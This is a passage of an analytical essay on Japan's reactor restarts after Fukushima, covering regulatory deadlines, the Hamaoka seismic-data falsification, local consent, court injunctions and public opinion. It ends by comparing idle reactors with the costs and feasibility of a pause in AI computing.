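Only Ohi-4 met its deadline, with two weeks to spare. The other nine reactors were shut down for a total of 51 months after theirs. Not all of that downtime was lost output, because some owners used it for periodic inspections. World Nuclear News' *Safety upgrades impact operation of Japanese units* reports that Kansai planned longer inspections for Takahama-3 and 4 around the construction. Mihama-3 fared worst, as its owner took almost five years to restart it after the detailed design approval, and it ran for only about three months before it had to stop again.

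On September 11, 2026, the NRA changed the rule. Owners still have five years, but the period now starts when the NRA completes its final check of the main plant, around the start of commercial operation. The NRA reasoned that an owner can concentrate on the facility once the main work is done. Before that point, the plant is unlikely to need the facility because its used fuel has cooled for so long.

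The change came shortly before Onagawa-2 would have had to stop on December 22, 2026. Tohoku Electric had postponed completion of the reactor's anti-terrorism facility to August 2028 because of a labor shortage, according to Rim Intelligence's *Tohoku Electric puts off completion of anti-terrorism facility at Onagawa*, so the shutdown would have lasted about 20 months. The new deadline is December 2029. Shimane-2's deadline moved from August 2028 to January 2030, and that of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 from September 2029 to April 2031.

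Onagawa-2 can now run for five years without a facility, whereas the old rule would have allowed it only two. The NRA has therefore relaxed the rule more than its comparison with past reactors suggests. It doesn't expect reactors to run for much longer without a facility than they have in the past, which is true compared with Sendai-1, which had about four and a half years.

### New delays in late 2026

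The new deadlines don't apply to reactors whose old deadlines had already expired, which excludes Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 and Tokai-2. In April 2026, the NRA argued that the work there was progressing and that the owners had announced completion dates. Both owners have since abandoned those dates.

TEPCO's facility for unit 7 was due in March 2025. In February 2025, the company postponed completion to August 2029. TEPCO's Takeyuki Inagaki blamed a shortage of workers and the time needed to review the detailed designs, according to The Japan Times (2025). On November 26, 2026, TEPCO announced that it would have to revise the schedule again. Its contractor had asked for changes to the work, and part of a major structure had uneven concrete. TEPCO did not give a new completion date in the notice or say whether the concrete was at unit 6 or 7, 日本時事新聞 reported. The delay at unit 7 will be more than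 a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026), so the reactor can't restart before the second half of 2030.

Unit 6 is running without its own facility. TEPCO had provisionally planned to finish it in September 2031, five months after the new deadline. If the company can't make up the time, the reactor will have to stop in April 2031.

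The two units have the same design and stand at the same plant, so it is hard to defend on safety grounds letting one run without the facility until 2031 while unit 7 can't run at all. The NRA may reasonably not want to reward an owner that missed its deadline, but keeping unit 7 off also makes Japan buy more gas.

Tokai-2 has a more basic problem, an unfinished seawall. On October 30, 2026, Japan Atomic Power postponed the end of the plant's safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期* (2026). The work was once due in March 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so it is now set to finish almost eight years late.

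The trouble is in the section of the wall across the plant's seawater intake. Two square pillars, each 15.5 meters wide, hold it up and reach down to rock about 60 meters below. To build each pillar, workers dug trenches for an outer frame, lowered in cages of steel bars weighing about 800 tonnes, and poured concrete around them. They would then dig out the middle and fill it with steel and concrete as well.

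In June 2023, workers digging out the southern pillar found bent steel bars and gaps in the frame's concrete. The northern pillar had similar defects, and some of its steel had stuck 70 centimeters too high. Soil had fallen from the trench walls, and one steel cage had hit another while being lowered.

Japan Atomic Power first proposed adding more steel in the middle and still counting the damaged frame as part of the foundation. After discussions with the NRA, it agreed in August 2024 to leave the frame in the ground but not rely on it. This cut the pillars' calculated stiffness to about a quarter of the original design's, so the company has to strengthen the surrounding soil, add steel plates and enlarge the foundations. The company says that in August 2026 the NRA found its explanation of the new design broadly acceptable. The company hasn't set a date for loading fuel.

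### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric applied for safety reviews of Hamaoka-4 in February 2014 and Hamaoka-3 in June 2015. Because of the site's high earthquake risk, the review centered on the estimate of the strongest shaking the reactors could face.

Engineers estimate shaking by simulating an earthquake many times under different conditions. Each run gives a somewhat different seismic wave, a record of how the ground would move. Chubu told the NRA that it calculated sets of 20 waves and chose the one closest to the average as the "representative wave." Its employees actually chose the representative wave first, then selected the other 19 to make it look closest to the average, as described in Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

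An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose an unfiltered set of simulations gives peaks between 800 and 1,200 gal, averaging 1,000. An engineer who wants a lower figure can choose a wave of 900 gal, run many more simulations and keep only 19 that average about 900. The reviewer then sees 20 genuine calculations with the chosen wave in the middle, and nothing looks wrong unless the reviewer also sees the discarded waves.

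Chubu set up a committee of outside experts, which reported in September 2026. The committee examined 225 suspect assessments of ground shaking and found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208. The falsification had begun by about 2012, before Chubu filed either application. Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

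The committee linked the falsification to pressure over delays. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a main business goal and harshly reprimanded the team handling the review for taking so long. A higher estimate of shaking would have meant more strengthening work and a later restart, which gave the engineers a reason to keep the figure down and managers a reason not to look closely.

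The NRA had been reviewing Hamaoka for more than a decade when a whistleblower's tip exposed the scheme. The NRA suspended the review in December 2025, and Chubu disclosed the problem on January 5, 2026. On September 14, the company announced that it would withdraw both applications and that its president, Kingo Hayashi, and its chairman, Satoru Katsuno, would resign. Hayashi said that Chubu would reapply after reforming itself.

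The personal penalties were mild. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), a Jiji Press report, lists action against seven former executives. Chubu asked Katsuno, who was president during the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay voluntarily. A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department has to return half of two years' salary. The company did not punish Hayashi because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

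Even a long review may not be careful if the regulator sees only the results that the owner chooses to submit. The NRA could run some of the simulations itself, or require owners to register their method before seeing any results and then submit every run. Chubu could then have cheated only by falsifying the simulations, which reviewers could have detected by repeating them.

### Whether the rules were too strict

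Power companies, business groups and some politicians have complained for years that the NRA is too slow and demands too much. They point to its own standard processing time of two years for a basic design review, which only seven of the 18 approvals met. The NRA has replied that the length of a review depends largely on how well the owner answers its questions, and that it can't approve a reactor to suit a business plan.

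The NRA has the better argument on the basic design reviews. Sendai-1 shows that an owner with a manageable site and a cautious estimate could pass in 14 months. In two of the worst cases, Tsuruga-2 and Hamaoka, the owners misled the reviewers. In a faster review, the NRA would have been more likely to accept Chubu's figures for Hamaoka.

The companies have a stronger case on the specialized safety facilities. For the ten reactors above, the median time from the first application to a finished facility was almost exactly five years, so an owner working at that pace had to apply by the day the five-year period began to meet the deadline. Kansai applied for Takahama-3 seven months before that day and still finished four months late. The NRA's reviews accounted for much of the time. At Sendai-1, it spent about three years reviewing the basic and detailed designs and approved the last part of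 the detailed design 13 months before the deadline.

But some owners also wasted time. Kansai waited about 18 months after the period began before applying for Mihama-3, Ohi-3 and Ohi-4. It finished those facilities 41 to 51 months after applying, so it could have met all three deadlines by applying promptly.

TEPCO argues that a missing facility doesn't immediately make a plant less safe, because other new equipment already protects the plant. TEPCO has an interest in saying this, but the NRA also classes the facility as a backup and has allowed reactors to run for years without one. The risk of running Sendai-1 was hardly different in the 61st month than in the 60th, when the NRA still allowed it. The best reason for the shutdowns was to make the deadline credible, since owners who expected an extension would have had little incentive to hurry.

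If parliament had given it the power, the NRA could have kept up that pressure with less fuel use and pollution, for instance by imposing a fine that rose every month. The NRA decides whether a reactor meets the rules, so it doesn't consider the fuel use and pollution that result from another idle month.

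## Local consent, courts and national politics

By August 2026, the NRA had approved the basic designs of 18 reactors, three of which had not returned to service. Unfinished construction is now the main obstacle at those three, but other approved reactors have stood idle for a year or more for reasons unrelated to engineering. A restart also needs the agreement of the host town and prefecture, and residents can ask a court to stop a reactor that has passed every review. Every national government since December 2012 has wanted restarts, but none could overrule a governor or a judge.

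### Why companies wait for local consent

*Disagreeing with 'local agreement'* (Nakazawa and Tatsumi, 2021) points out that local governments have no legal authority over restarts. Their influence comes mainly from the safety agreements that power companies sign with the governments around a plant. These normally require the company to get local agreement before making a major change at the plant.

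The custom of seeking local consent can hold even where written agreements don't require it. The main safety agreement for the Hamaoka nuclear plant doesn't mention consent, and a supplementary document requires only consultation. Yet before the Fukushima accident, Chubu Electric sought approval for new reactors there from the surrounding district, then the host city, then three neighboring cities and finally the prefecture.

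No power company has restarted a reactor against the wishes of its host prefecture, so no court has had to rule on whether it could. Even a company that won such a case would gain little, because it would need the same governor's cooperation for its next project, such as extra storage for used fuel, and it relies on the prefecture to organize any evacuation. Prefectures can also tax nuclear fuel. The national government doesn't encourage companies to restart reactors without local support. The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* describes local understanding as essential.

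It is less clear who counts as local. Before the accident, emergency plans covered roughly the area within 10 kilometers of a plant. They now extend to 30 kilometers, and every municipality in that zone must prepare an evacuation plan. Most of these municipalities still have no say in a restart. Around Genkai, in southwestern Japan, four of the eight mayors in the zone opposed restarts, according to JAIF. Kyushu Electric sought agreement only from the town of Genkai and Saga prefecture, and restarted two reactors in 2018.

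In 2018, Japan Atomic Power agreed to give five cities around the Tokai-2 nuclear plant a say in its restart, alongside the host village. The municipalities around the Hamaoka plant sought the same and failed. The agreement that the seven in its outer zone signed in 2016 doesn't mention consent. Nakazawa and Tatsumi report that a restart would have been almost impossible if all seven had needed to agree.

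In a 2019 survey of 2,052 residents of Hamaoka's prefecture, Nakazawa and Tatsumi found that most people didn't support the usual process. Many wanted a wider area included, such as cities that use the electricity and places where an accident would hurt the reputation of local products. Campaigners in four prefectures proposed referendums between 2012 and 2020, and all four assemblies rejected them. Opponents argued that a referendum would have no legal force, that the question was too technical for ordinary voters and that energy policy was a national matter.

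### What host communities receive

Since 1974, the state has taxed electricity and paid part of the money to communities that host power plants. Host towns also collect property tax on the plants, though the revenue shrinks as the plants depreciate. Local businesses earn money from plant workers and inspections. When a court stopped the Takahama reactors in March 2016, local leaders in Fukui were dismayed because they had approved the restart expecting state aid to resume, according to The Japan Times' *Takahama injunction delivers body blow to Japan's nuclear power industry* (2016).

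The grants cover a smaller area than the evacuation duties. Niigata prefecture, which hosts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will receive about 12 billion yen in grants in fiscal 2026, but only part of the 30-kilometer zone around the plant qualifies, which the prefecture calls irrational. A town 25 kilometers from a reactor may therefore have to plan for an accident without receiving a grant or having a say in the restart, so it has little reason to support one.

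### Kagoshima's quick decision

Local consent can come quickly, as it did in Kagoshima, the prefecture that hosts Sendai-1 and 2. The host city agreed on October 28, 2014, and the prefectural assembly and governor agreed on November 7, 58 days after the NRA approved the basic designs. The governor, Yuichiro Ito, had decided that no one else needed to consent. The NRA was still reviewing the detailed designs at that point, so local consent caused no delay.

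Ito lost the next election, in July 2016, to Satoshi Mitazono, who had promised to ask Kyushu Electric to stop the reactors. He made the request that August. The company refused, offered extra inspections and kept the reactors running until their next scheduled shutdowns. A governor can keep an idle reactor off by not agreeing to its restart, which is how governors helped shut down the fleet in 2011, but Mitazono had no comparable power over a reactor that was already running.

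### Eight years in Niigata

Niigata's decision took much longer, partly because TEPCO owned the plant. Governor Hirohiko Izumida would not discuss a restart until investigators had fully explained the Fukushima accident. In 2013, he let TEPCO apply to the NRA on condition that it not use its new filtered vents without local agreement. In February 2016, after questions from Niigata's expert committee, TEPCO admitted that under its own manual it could have announced the Fukushima meltdowns within days, instead of two months later.

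Ryuichi Yoneyama, elected governor of Niigata in October 2016, wanted three reviews finished before any decision on restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. They covered the accident's causes, its effects on people's health and lives, and evacuation. Hideyo Hanazumi succeeded him in June 2018, six months after the NRA had approved the basic design of the plant's Units 6 and 7. Hanazumi continued the reviews, which ended in 2023, and promised to seek the public's judgment before deciding on a restart.

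The economy ministry formally asked Niigata's governor to accept the restart of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in March 2024. Campaigners then gathered more than 140,000 signatures for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal in April 2025. In a survey the prefecture published that autumn, 60% of residents disagreed that conditions for a restart were in place. Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan clears Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 restart* reports that opponents were a majority in four of the nine municipalities surveyed within 30 kilometers of the plant.

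In October 2025, TEPCO offered the prefecture about 100 billion yen for regional development. Running both reactors would raise the company's earnings by about the same amount each year, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*.

On November 21, 2025, Hanazumi announced that he would accept the restart if the national government gave satisfactory answers on seven points. His reasons included the NRA's approval and eastern Japan's weak power supply and high electricity prices. He asked the assembly, rather than voters, to decide whether he should stay in office. Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025) reports that he had said he would step down if he lost. The assembly backed him on December 22 in a motion attached to a small supplementary budget. He gave formal consent the next day, and unit 6 started up on January 21,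 2026.

Opponents fairly complained that the assembly's vote was a weak test of public opinion, because an assembly that had already refused a referendum was unlikely to remove a governor who wanted the restart. Hanazumi could have called an election on the question instead.

Niigata prefecture wasn't responsible for most of the eight-year delay between the NRA's approval and the prefecture's consent. The NRA's security ban accounted for 32 months, and TEPCO finished preparing unit 6 only in October 2025, so waiting for consent delayed that reactor by about three months. The wait affected unit 7 more, because it had already lasted 16 months when the reactor's deadline for a specialized safety facility passed.

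### What happened to the seven conditions

Niigata asked the national government to report on the seven points at least once a year. The first report arrived on November 20, 2026. The table draws on 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

| Niigata's request | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explain the need for nuclear power and its safety | Advertisements in newspapers, at Niigata station and at bus stops |
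| Keep reassessing safety | Found that a new study of undersea faults does not affect units 6 and 7 |
| Strengthen the state's role in an emergency | Published a guide to sheltering indoors; planned talks between private companies and emergency services had not begun |
| Improve evacuation roads, snow clearing and shelters | Secured this year's funding and began work on 24 of about 50 shelters |
| Take responsibility for used fuel, military threats and compensation | Widened the no-fly zone for drones from about 300 meters to 1,000 |
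| Make TEPCO more trustworthy | The government's monitoring team met twice, the second time for 20 minutes |
| Reform the grants | Awarded Niigata about 12 billion yen; gave no answer on covering the whole 30-kilometer zone |

Evacuation roads were the largest unfinished job. The prefecture has identified 88 places on its main escape routes that need wider roads, stronger bridges, protection from landslides or better snow clearing. By September 2026, work was under way at seven, and the other 81 were still being surveyed or designed. The prefecture aims to complete 82% by March 2030. Of the 24 shelters, 22 were still being designed.

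About 416,000 people live within 30 kilometers of the plant. In the most serious emergencies, the 18,000 closest to it would leave before any radioactive release, while the rest would first stay indoors. Heavy snow throughout the area may make even good roads impassable until someone clears them.

The government answered in December 2025 with promises of future work, and Niigata consented before seeing most of the results. The prefecture gave up much of its bargaining power, because its consent covered both reactors and unit 6 is already running. Niigata could have made its consent conditional on completed roads, but the restart would then have had to wait until after 2030.

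### How residents use the courts

Many plaintiffs live in places that have no say in local consent. The residents who stopped Takahama lived in Shiga, a neighboring prefecture, and a group that stopped Ikata-3 lived across the sea in Yamaguchi.

Residents can seek an injunction against the power company, arguing that an accident would violate their personal rights, which include the right to life and health. A temporary injunction takes effect at once, while an ordinary judgment usually has no effect until the appeals end. Residents can also sue the state to cancel a reactor's permit. In 2025, the Nagoya District Court held that anyone living within 170 kilometers of the Takahama plant, an area that includes Kyoto, Osaka and Nagoya, could bring such a case, but it ruled against the residents who had sued.

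A central dispute is who bears the burden of proof. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that residents challenging a permit bore it in principle, but that the government must first show its decision was reasonable, because it held all the safety documents. Residents seeking injunctions want the same rule to apply to power companies. They made this argument in a Mihama-3 case and lost, according to the decision published by Courts of Japan.

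| Reactor | Order | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama-3 and 4 | March 2016, Otsu District Court | Inadequate proof of safety | Osaka High Court lifted it in March 2017 |
| Ikata-3 | December 2017, Hiroshima High Court | A huge volcanic eruption | The same court lifted it in September 2018 |
| Ikata-3 | January 2020, Hiroshima High Court | A possible nearby fault and volcanic ash | The same court lifted it in March 2021 |
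| Tokai-2 | March 2021, Mito District Court | Inadequate evacuation plans | Japan Atomic Power appealed |

### Takahama: stopping a running reactor

Takahama-3 had been running for less than six weeks when the Otsu court issued its order on March 9, 2016. Kansai Electric shut the reactor down the next day, the first time a Japanese court order had stopped an operating reactor. Takahama-4 was already off because of an electrical fault.

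The 29 residents had argued that the NRA's approval didn't prove the reactors were safe, and Judge Yoshihiko Yamamoto agreed. According to JAIF, he found that Kansai had not explained its safety measures well enough, and he raised doubts about its tsunami protection and the evacuation plans. He effectively required the company to convince the court as well as the regulator.

The Osaka High Court disagreed a year later and accepted that the reactors were safe. The residents decided not to appeal, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactor restarts after lifting of injunction*. Kansai had meanwhile dropped a planned price cut, so its customers paid for a year's delay that the High Court considered unjustified.

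### Ikata-3: volcanoes and faults

Ikata-3 is about 130 kilometers from Mount Aso, a volcano on the island of Kyushu. About 90,000 years ago, a very large eruption of Aso spread hot gas and ash across much of the region. In December 2017, the Hiroshima High Court reasoned that scientists could not rule out another eruption that large during the reactor's life, or show that the gas and ash from the earlier one had not reached the site. It concluded that the site was unsuitable under the NRA's own volcano guidelines. The court's temporary order would have expired at the end of September 2018.

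Different judges at the same court lifted it a few days before then. They considered such an eruption extremely unlikely and thought society accepted the risk, since it made no other preparations for one. This seems the better argument, because an eruption on that scale would kill huge numbers of people in Kyushu whether or not Ikata-3 was running.

The court issued the January 2020 order because it found that Shikoku Electric had not properly investigated whether an active fault lay close to the plant and had underestimated the ash from a smaller Aso eruption. Another panel reversed the order in March 2021. The order caused only part of the outage, since the reactor had been off for inspection since December 2019 and stayed off after the reversal because the company missed its March 2021 deadline for a specialized safety facility. In February 2026, a court in Yamaguchi dismissed a related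 suit by 162 residents, finding no concrete danger to them, according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor* (2026).

### Tokai-2: the evacuation ruling

The Tokai-2 judgment is the most important of the four because the court accepted the plant's design. Nuclear safety relies on five layers of protection. The first four prevent accidents and limit their damage inside the plant, and the fifth protects the public if radioactive material escapes. The Mito court found no serious fault with the first four, but it reasoned that because engineering cannot rule out an accident, a plant without a workable fifth layer puts its neighbors in concrete danger.

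About 940,000 people lived within 30 kilometers of Tokai-2. By the time the hearings closed in July 2020, only five of the 14 municipalities in the zone had evacuation plans, and those five were among the easier cases. Mito would have to move 271,000 people to 40 other municipalities. The court also criticized the completed plans for not dealing properly with collapsed houses or blocked roads, which a large earthquake could cause along with a nuclear accident.

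The court ruled for the 79 plaintiffs who lived within 30 kilometers and against the other 145. Judge Eiko Maeda called the emergency preparations "extremely inadequate," according to AP (2021). Japan Atomic Power argued in its appeal that the plans were still being prepared and that it was too early for a court to judge them, JAIF reported. The ruling had no immediate effect, and the reactor could not have restarted anyway because its seawall was unfinished.

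Residents near Onagawa-2 made a similar argument about evacuation and lost. The court required them to prove a concrete danger by showing that a serious accident might actually happen, as a judgment published by Courts of Japan explains, and the high court dismissed their appeal. The Mito court, by contrast, treated a missing evacuation plan as dangerous in itself. The Mito approach fits the purpose of emergency planning better, since the plans are for accidents that engineers failed to foresee. But applied strictly, it could keep almost any plant near a city closed forever.

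### The residents' recent losses

In December 2020, the Osaka District Court ruled for residents and canceled the permit for the Ohi-3 and 4 reactors. Engineers estimate the size of a possible earthquake from the size of a fault, using a formula that gives an average. Real earthquakes can be larger, and the NRA's guidelines called for considering this variation. The court found that the NRA had not examined whether to add a margin to the estimate.

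The reactors could keep running during the appeal, and in May 2026 the Osaka High Court reversed the decision. The court held that the guidelines did not require a margin on top of the average, and that Kansai had already made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculation, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors* (2026). The NRA had deleted the disputed clause in 2022.

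Residents have lost several other cases recently. In November 2025, a high court branch refused to stop Mihama-3 and the four Takahama reactors, calling the claimed risks abstract (Jiji Press, *Court Rejects Injunctions against Mihama, Takahama Nuclear Reactors*, 2025). In January 2026, Kyushu Electric Power and the state won two appeals over Genkai (Kyushu Electric Power, *Judgments Issued in the Appeal Trials of the Lawsuit Seeking an Injunction*, 2026). In July 2026, a Kyoto court rejected a suit by some 3,400 people against Ohi (Jiji Press, *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

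### From a phase-out to new reactors

Noda's government restarted two reactors at Ohi in 2012, but that September it announced a strategy to end nuclear power in the 2030s by building no new reactors and closing existing ones after 40 years. Business groups objected, and so did Aomori, the northern prefecture that stores used fuel on the understanding that Japan will reprocess it. Five days after the announcement, the cabinet agreed to take the strategy into account but did not adopt it as policy.

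The Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe dropped the goal. In its 2014 energy plan, his government called nuclear power an important source of steady supply but promised to reduce dependence on it as far as possible. In 2015, the government set a target for nuclear power to supply 20-22% of electricity by 2030. Nuclear power supplied 9% in 2024.

Policy changed again after fuel prices rose in 2022. That August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed building new reactors and letting existing ones operate longer. He also wanted seven more approved reactors to restart from the summer of 2023. Two restarted that year, and five had restarted by late 2026. The other two, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 and Tokai-2, are still idle.

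The February 2025 energy plan removed the promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power and set a target for it of about 20% of electricity in fiscal 2040. The plan's forecast for electricity use that year is 1,100 to 1,200 terawatt-hours, so nuclear power would have to supply 220 to 240 terawatt-hours. All 33 operable reactors, running at 80% of capacity, would produce about 232 terawatt-hours. The target therefore depends on nearly every host prefecture agreeing to a restart, or on new reactors. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, is promoting new reactors, and her government has announced public funding for them, according to Insurance Journal.

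Governments that favored restarting reactors have been in power continuously for 14 years. They helped by changing the accounting rules, extending reactor lifetimes and asking governors for consent, but they couldn't control how quickly the restarts happened.

### What the public wanted

Clear opposition to nuclear power rose from 20-30% before the accident to about 70% within months, according to polls cited in *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (Sun, Kurosaki and McLellan, 2026). The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper critical of nuclear power, has since regularly polled people on whether they support restarting idle reactors.

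| Asahi poll | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 28% | 59% |
| February 2018 | 27% | 61% |
| February 2021 | 32% | 53% |
| February 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |

Restarting nine reactors between 2015 and 2018 barely changed public opinion. Support rose sharply only after fuel and electricity became expensive, which suggests that more people changed their minds because of higher bills than because of several years of operation without a serious accident.

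Most voters also seem to have paid little attention to the issue. Sun and colleagues found that online searches about nuclear plants fell nearly to their pre-accident level within a year, and that interest was then concentrated in prefectures with reactors. This may help explain how a party that wanted restarts kept winning national elections while most people opposed them.

### The arguments over restarting

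Opponents of restarts have a strong argument on evacuation. The NRA doesn't review evacuation plans when it approves a reactor, so no national regulator can refuse a restart on the grounds that residents couldn't get away. On January 1, 2024, an earthquake on the Noto peninsula destroyed houses and cut roads around the idle Shika plant. If the plant had also had an accident, many residents could neither have stayed safely indoors nor driven out. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the Tokai-2 plaintiffs, told AP that a fully adequate evacuation plan is impossible.

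An idle plant still needs an evacuation plan, but its used fuel has cooled enough that people would have far longer to leave in an accident. The evacuation argument therefore applies mostly to running reactors. It is strongest at Tokai-2, where more than twice as many people live within 30 kilometers as at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

Opponents also point out that Japan has no permanent site for its nuclear waste. It has almost 20,000 tonnes of used fuel, and the reprocessing plant in Aomori, once due in 1997, is still unfinished. If a reactor's storage pool fills up, the reactor has to stop. The state is studying five areas for a permanent underground site, up from three a year earlier, but expects the full investigation to take about 20 years. Weeks after Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 restarted, the economy minister proposed studying one of the five, Minamitorishima, a remote island with no permanent residents,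 according to Michigan Public's *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026). Japan needs a site even if no reactor ever runs again, so the lack of one is a better argument against decades of further operation than against any single restart.

TEPCO has given people particular reason to distrust it. On November 19, 2026, Niigata complained to the company about continuing security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Someone had left a controlled area using a colleague's ID card, and a gate had been faulty since about 2016 (日本時事新聞, *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から*, 2026). Less than three years earlier, the NRA had lifted a ban it had imposed over similar problems.

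Supporters of restarts reply that keeping reactors off also has risks. Japan has to burn imported fuel instead, which costs money, pollutes the air and exposes the country to foreign crises. The reactors that have restarted have much better protection than they had in 2011. Hanazumi accepted that some risk would remain, but told residents that "we cannot halt the restart based merely on vague anxieties," according to JAIF.

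Residents who know which road they would use to evacuate, and where a landslide would block it, have an objection that is harder to answer than a general fear of nuclear power. For most approved reactors, the benefits of restarting probably outweigh the remaining accident risk, given the deaths and costs associated with the long shutdown. But those benefits are spread across the country, while the people who would have to evacuate live near the reactors. A government that wants their consent could at least finish the evacuation roads first.

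## How idle data centers would differ from idle reactors

An idle data center would need much less care than an idle reactor, but idling it would cost far more per gigawatt. Japan replaced its lost nuclear power with electricity from other sources, whereas a compute pause is meant to leave the lost computing unreplaced. Data-center equipment also loses value quickly, and computing work can move to another country.

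In the table, "favorable" means that idling would be cheaper, safer or more effective for data centers than it was for Japan's reactors.

| | Idle reactors in Japan | Idle data centers | For a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the lost output | Gas, oil, coal and solar power | None, if the pause works | Unfavorable |
| Partial shutdown | A reactor makes only one product | Owners could stop training and keep inference | Favorable |
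| Owner's savings from stopping | Small | Small | Neutral |
| Wear while idle | Slow, with careful preservation | Probably very slow | Favorable |
| Share of working life lost in two years | 3% | About 40% | Unfavorable |
| Hazard at the site | Fuel needs constant cooling | Almost none | Favorable |
| Hazard elsewhere | None | Copies of trained models | Unfavorable |
| Demand moving abroad | Very little | Possible for most computing work | Unfavorable |
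| Yearly cost of a full shutdown | About 0.65% of GDP | Perhaps 1% of world product | Unfavorable |

### Lost output instead of a fuel bill

Japan could burn gas to replace its nuclear power without defeating the purpose of the shutdown, because doing so did not make the idle reactors any less safe. A compute pause would fail if developers could replace the idle chips with others elsewhere, because those chips could produce the same dangerous AI. The nearest Japanese parallel to a pause without substitutes is the rolling blackouts of March 2011, when TEPCO's customers went without electricity.

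Chip rents give a rough price for the computing lost when data centers sit idle. Researchers measure capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used data centers with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which is roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) put the rent of an H100 at about $2.10 an hour in December 2025. By September 2026 it was $3.28, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. At those prices, a gigawatt of computing would rent for $17 billion to $26 billion a year.

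Large customers seem to pay less. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts that year, so it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt if the growth was steady. Replacing the output of a 1-gigawatt reactor cost a little under $1 billion in fiscal 2013, the most expensive year. By this measure, idling a gigawatt of data centers would cost at least 13 times as much as idling a gigawatt of reactors.

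Even the rents probably understate the loss, because many customers would pay more than the market price to avoid going without. Idling a data center would also save little money. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, one that draws 1 gigawatt all year spends about $0.7 billion on electricity, around a twentieth of what OpenAI paid. As with a reactor, most of the cost is equipment, which the owner has to pay for whether or not it runs.

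### Stopping training but not inference

The same accelerators can train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next. Governments could therefore stop training and research while companies kept serving their existing models, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. Users would then avoid most of the loss from a pause.

In 2025, OpenAI had roughly a billion users and split its compute about evenly between research and inference. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year. If the other four split theirs as OpenAI did, the five used about 3 million for research and training, or 19% of the roughly 16 million operating worldwide. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ranked advertisements and posts on social media.

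Stopping research at the leading developers would affect about a fifth of the world's AI compute, and the owners of those chips could rent them out for inference instead of leaving them idle. Demand for inference was strong, and Epoch AI reported that prices for accelerator time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

A pause as deep as the one Buterin suggests would end most existing services, even if inference had priority over everything else. Cutting compute by 90% at the end of 2025 would have left about 1.6 million H100 equivalents in operation, roughly half of what the five developers were using for inference alone. A 99% cut would have left about a twentieth of what they were using for inference.

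The narrower pause would also be less effective. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, so a ban on the largest runs would let most experiments continue. Inference also contributes to research, because AI agents now write much of the code. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about once a month in the fall of 2026. If governments allowed all inference, companies could use their current models to design the next ones and start training them on the day the pause ended.

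### Two years out of five

A two-year shutdown takes up a small part of a reactor's 60-year limit, and under the 2023 law the owner may be able to recover that time. Accelerators have much shorter working lives, though their owners disagree about how short.

| Equipment and assumed working life | Share lost in two idle years |
|---|---|
| Reactor, 60 years | 3% |
| Accelerator, 10 years | 20% |
| Accelerator, 6 years | 33% |
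| Accelerator, 5 years | 40% |
| Accelerator, 3 years | 67% |

The big cloud companies assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years, up from three or four, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon went back from six years to five for some of its equipment because AI technology was developing faster, while Meta moved to five and a half at about the same time. Cooper thinks both can be right, because a company that plans to replace its servers sooner should assume a shorter life.

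Data centers typically retire their accelerators after three years, according to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, uses its accelerators for ten years. They do intensive work for five or six years and then lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

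These lives have little to do with chips wearing out in storage. Heat causes much of the wear, and a chip that is off stays cool. *GreenDynaMix* (2026) gives the industry's standard formula for how much faster a chip ages at a high temperature than at a low one:

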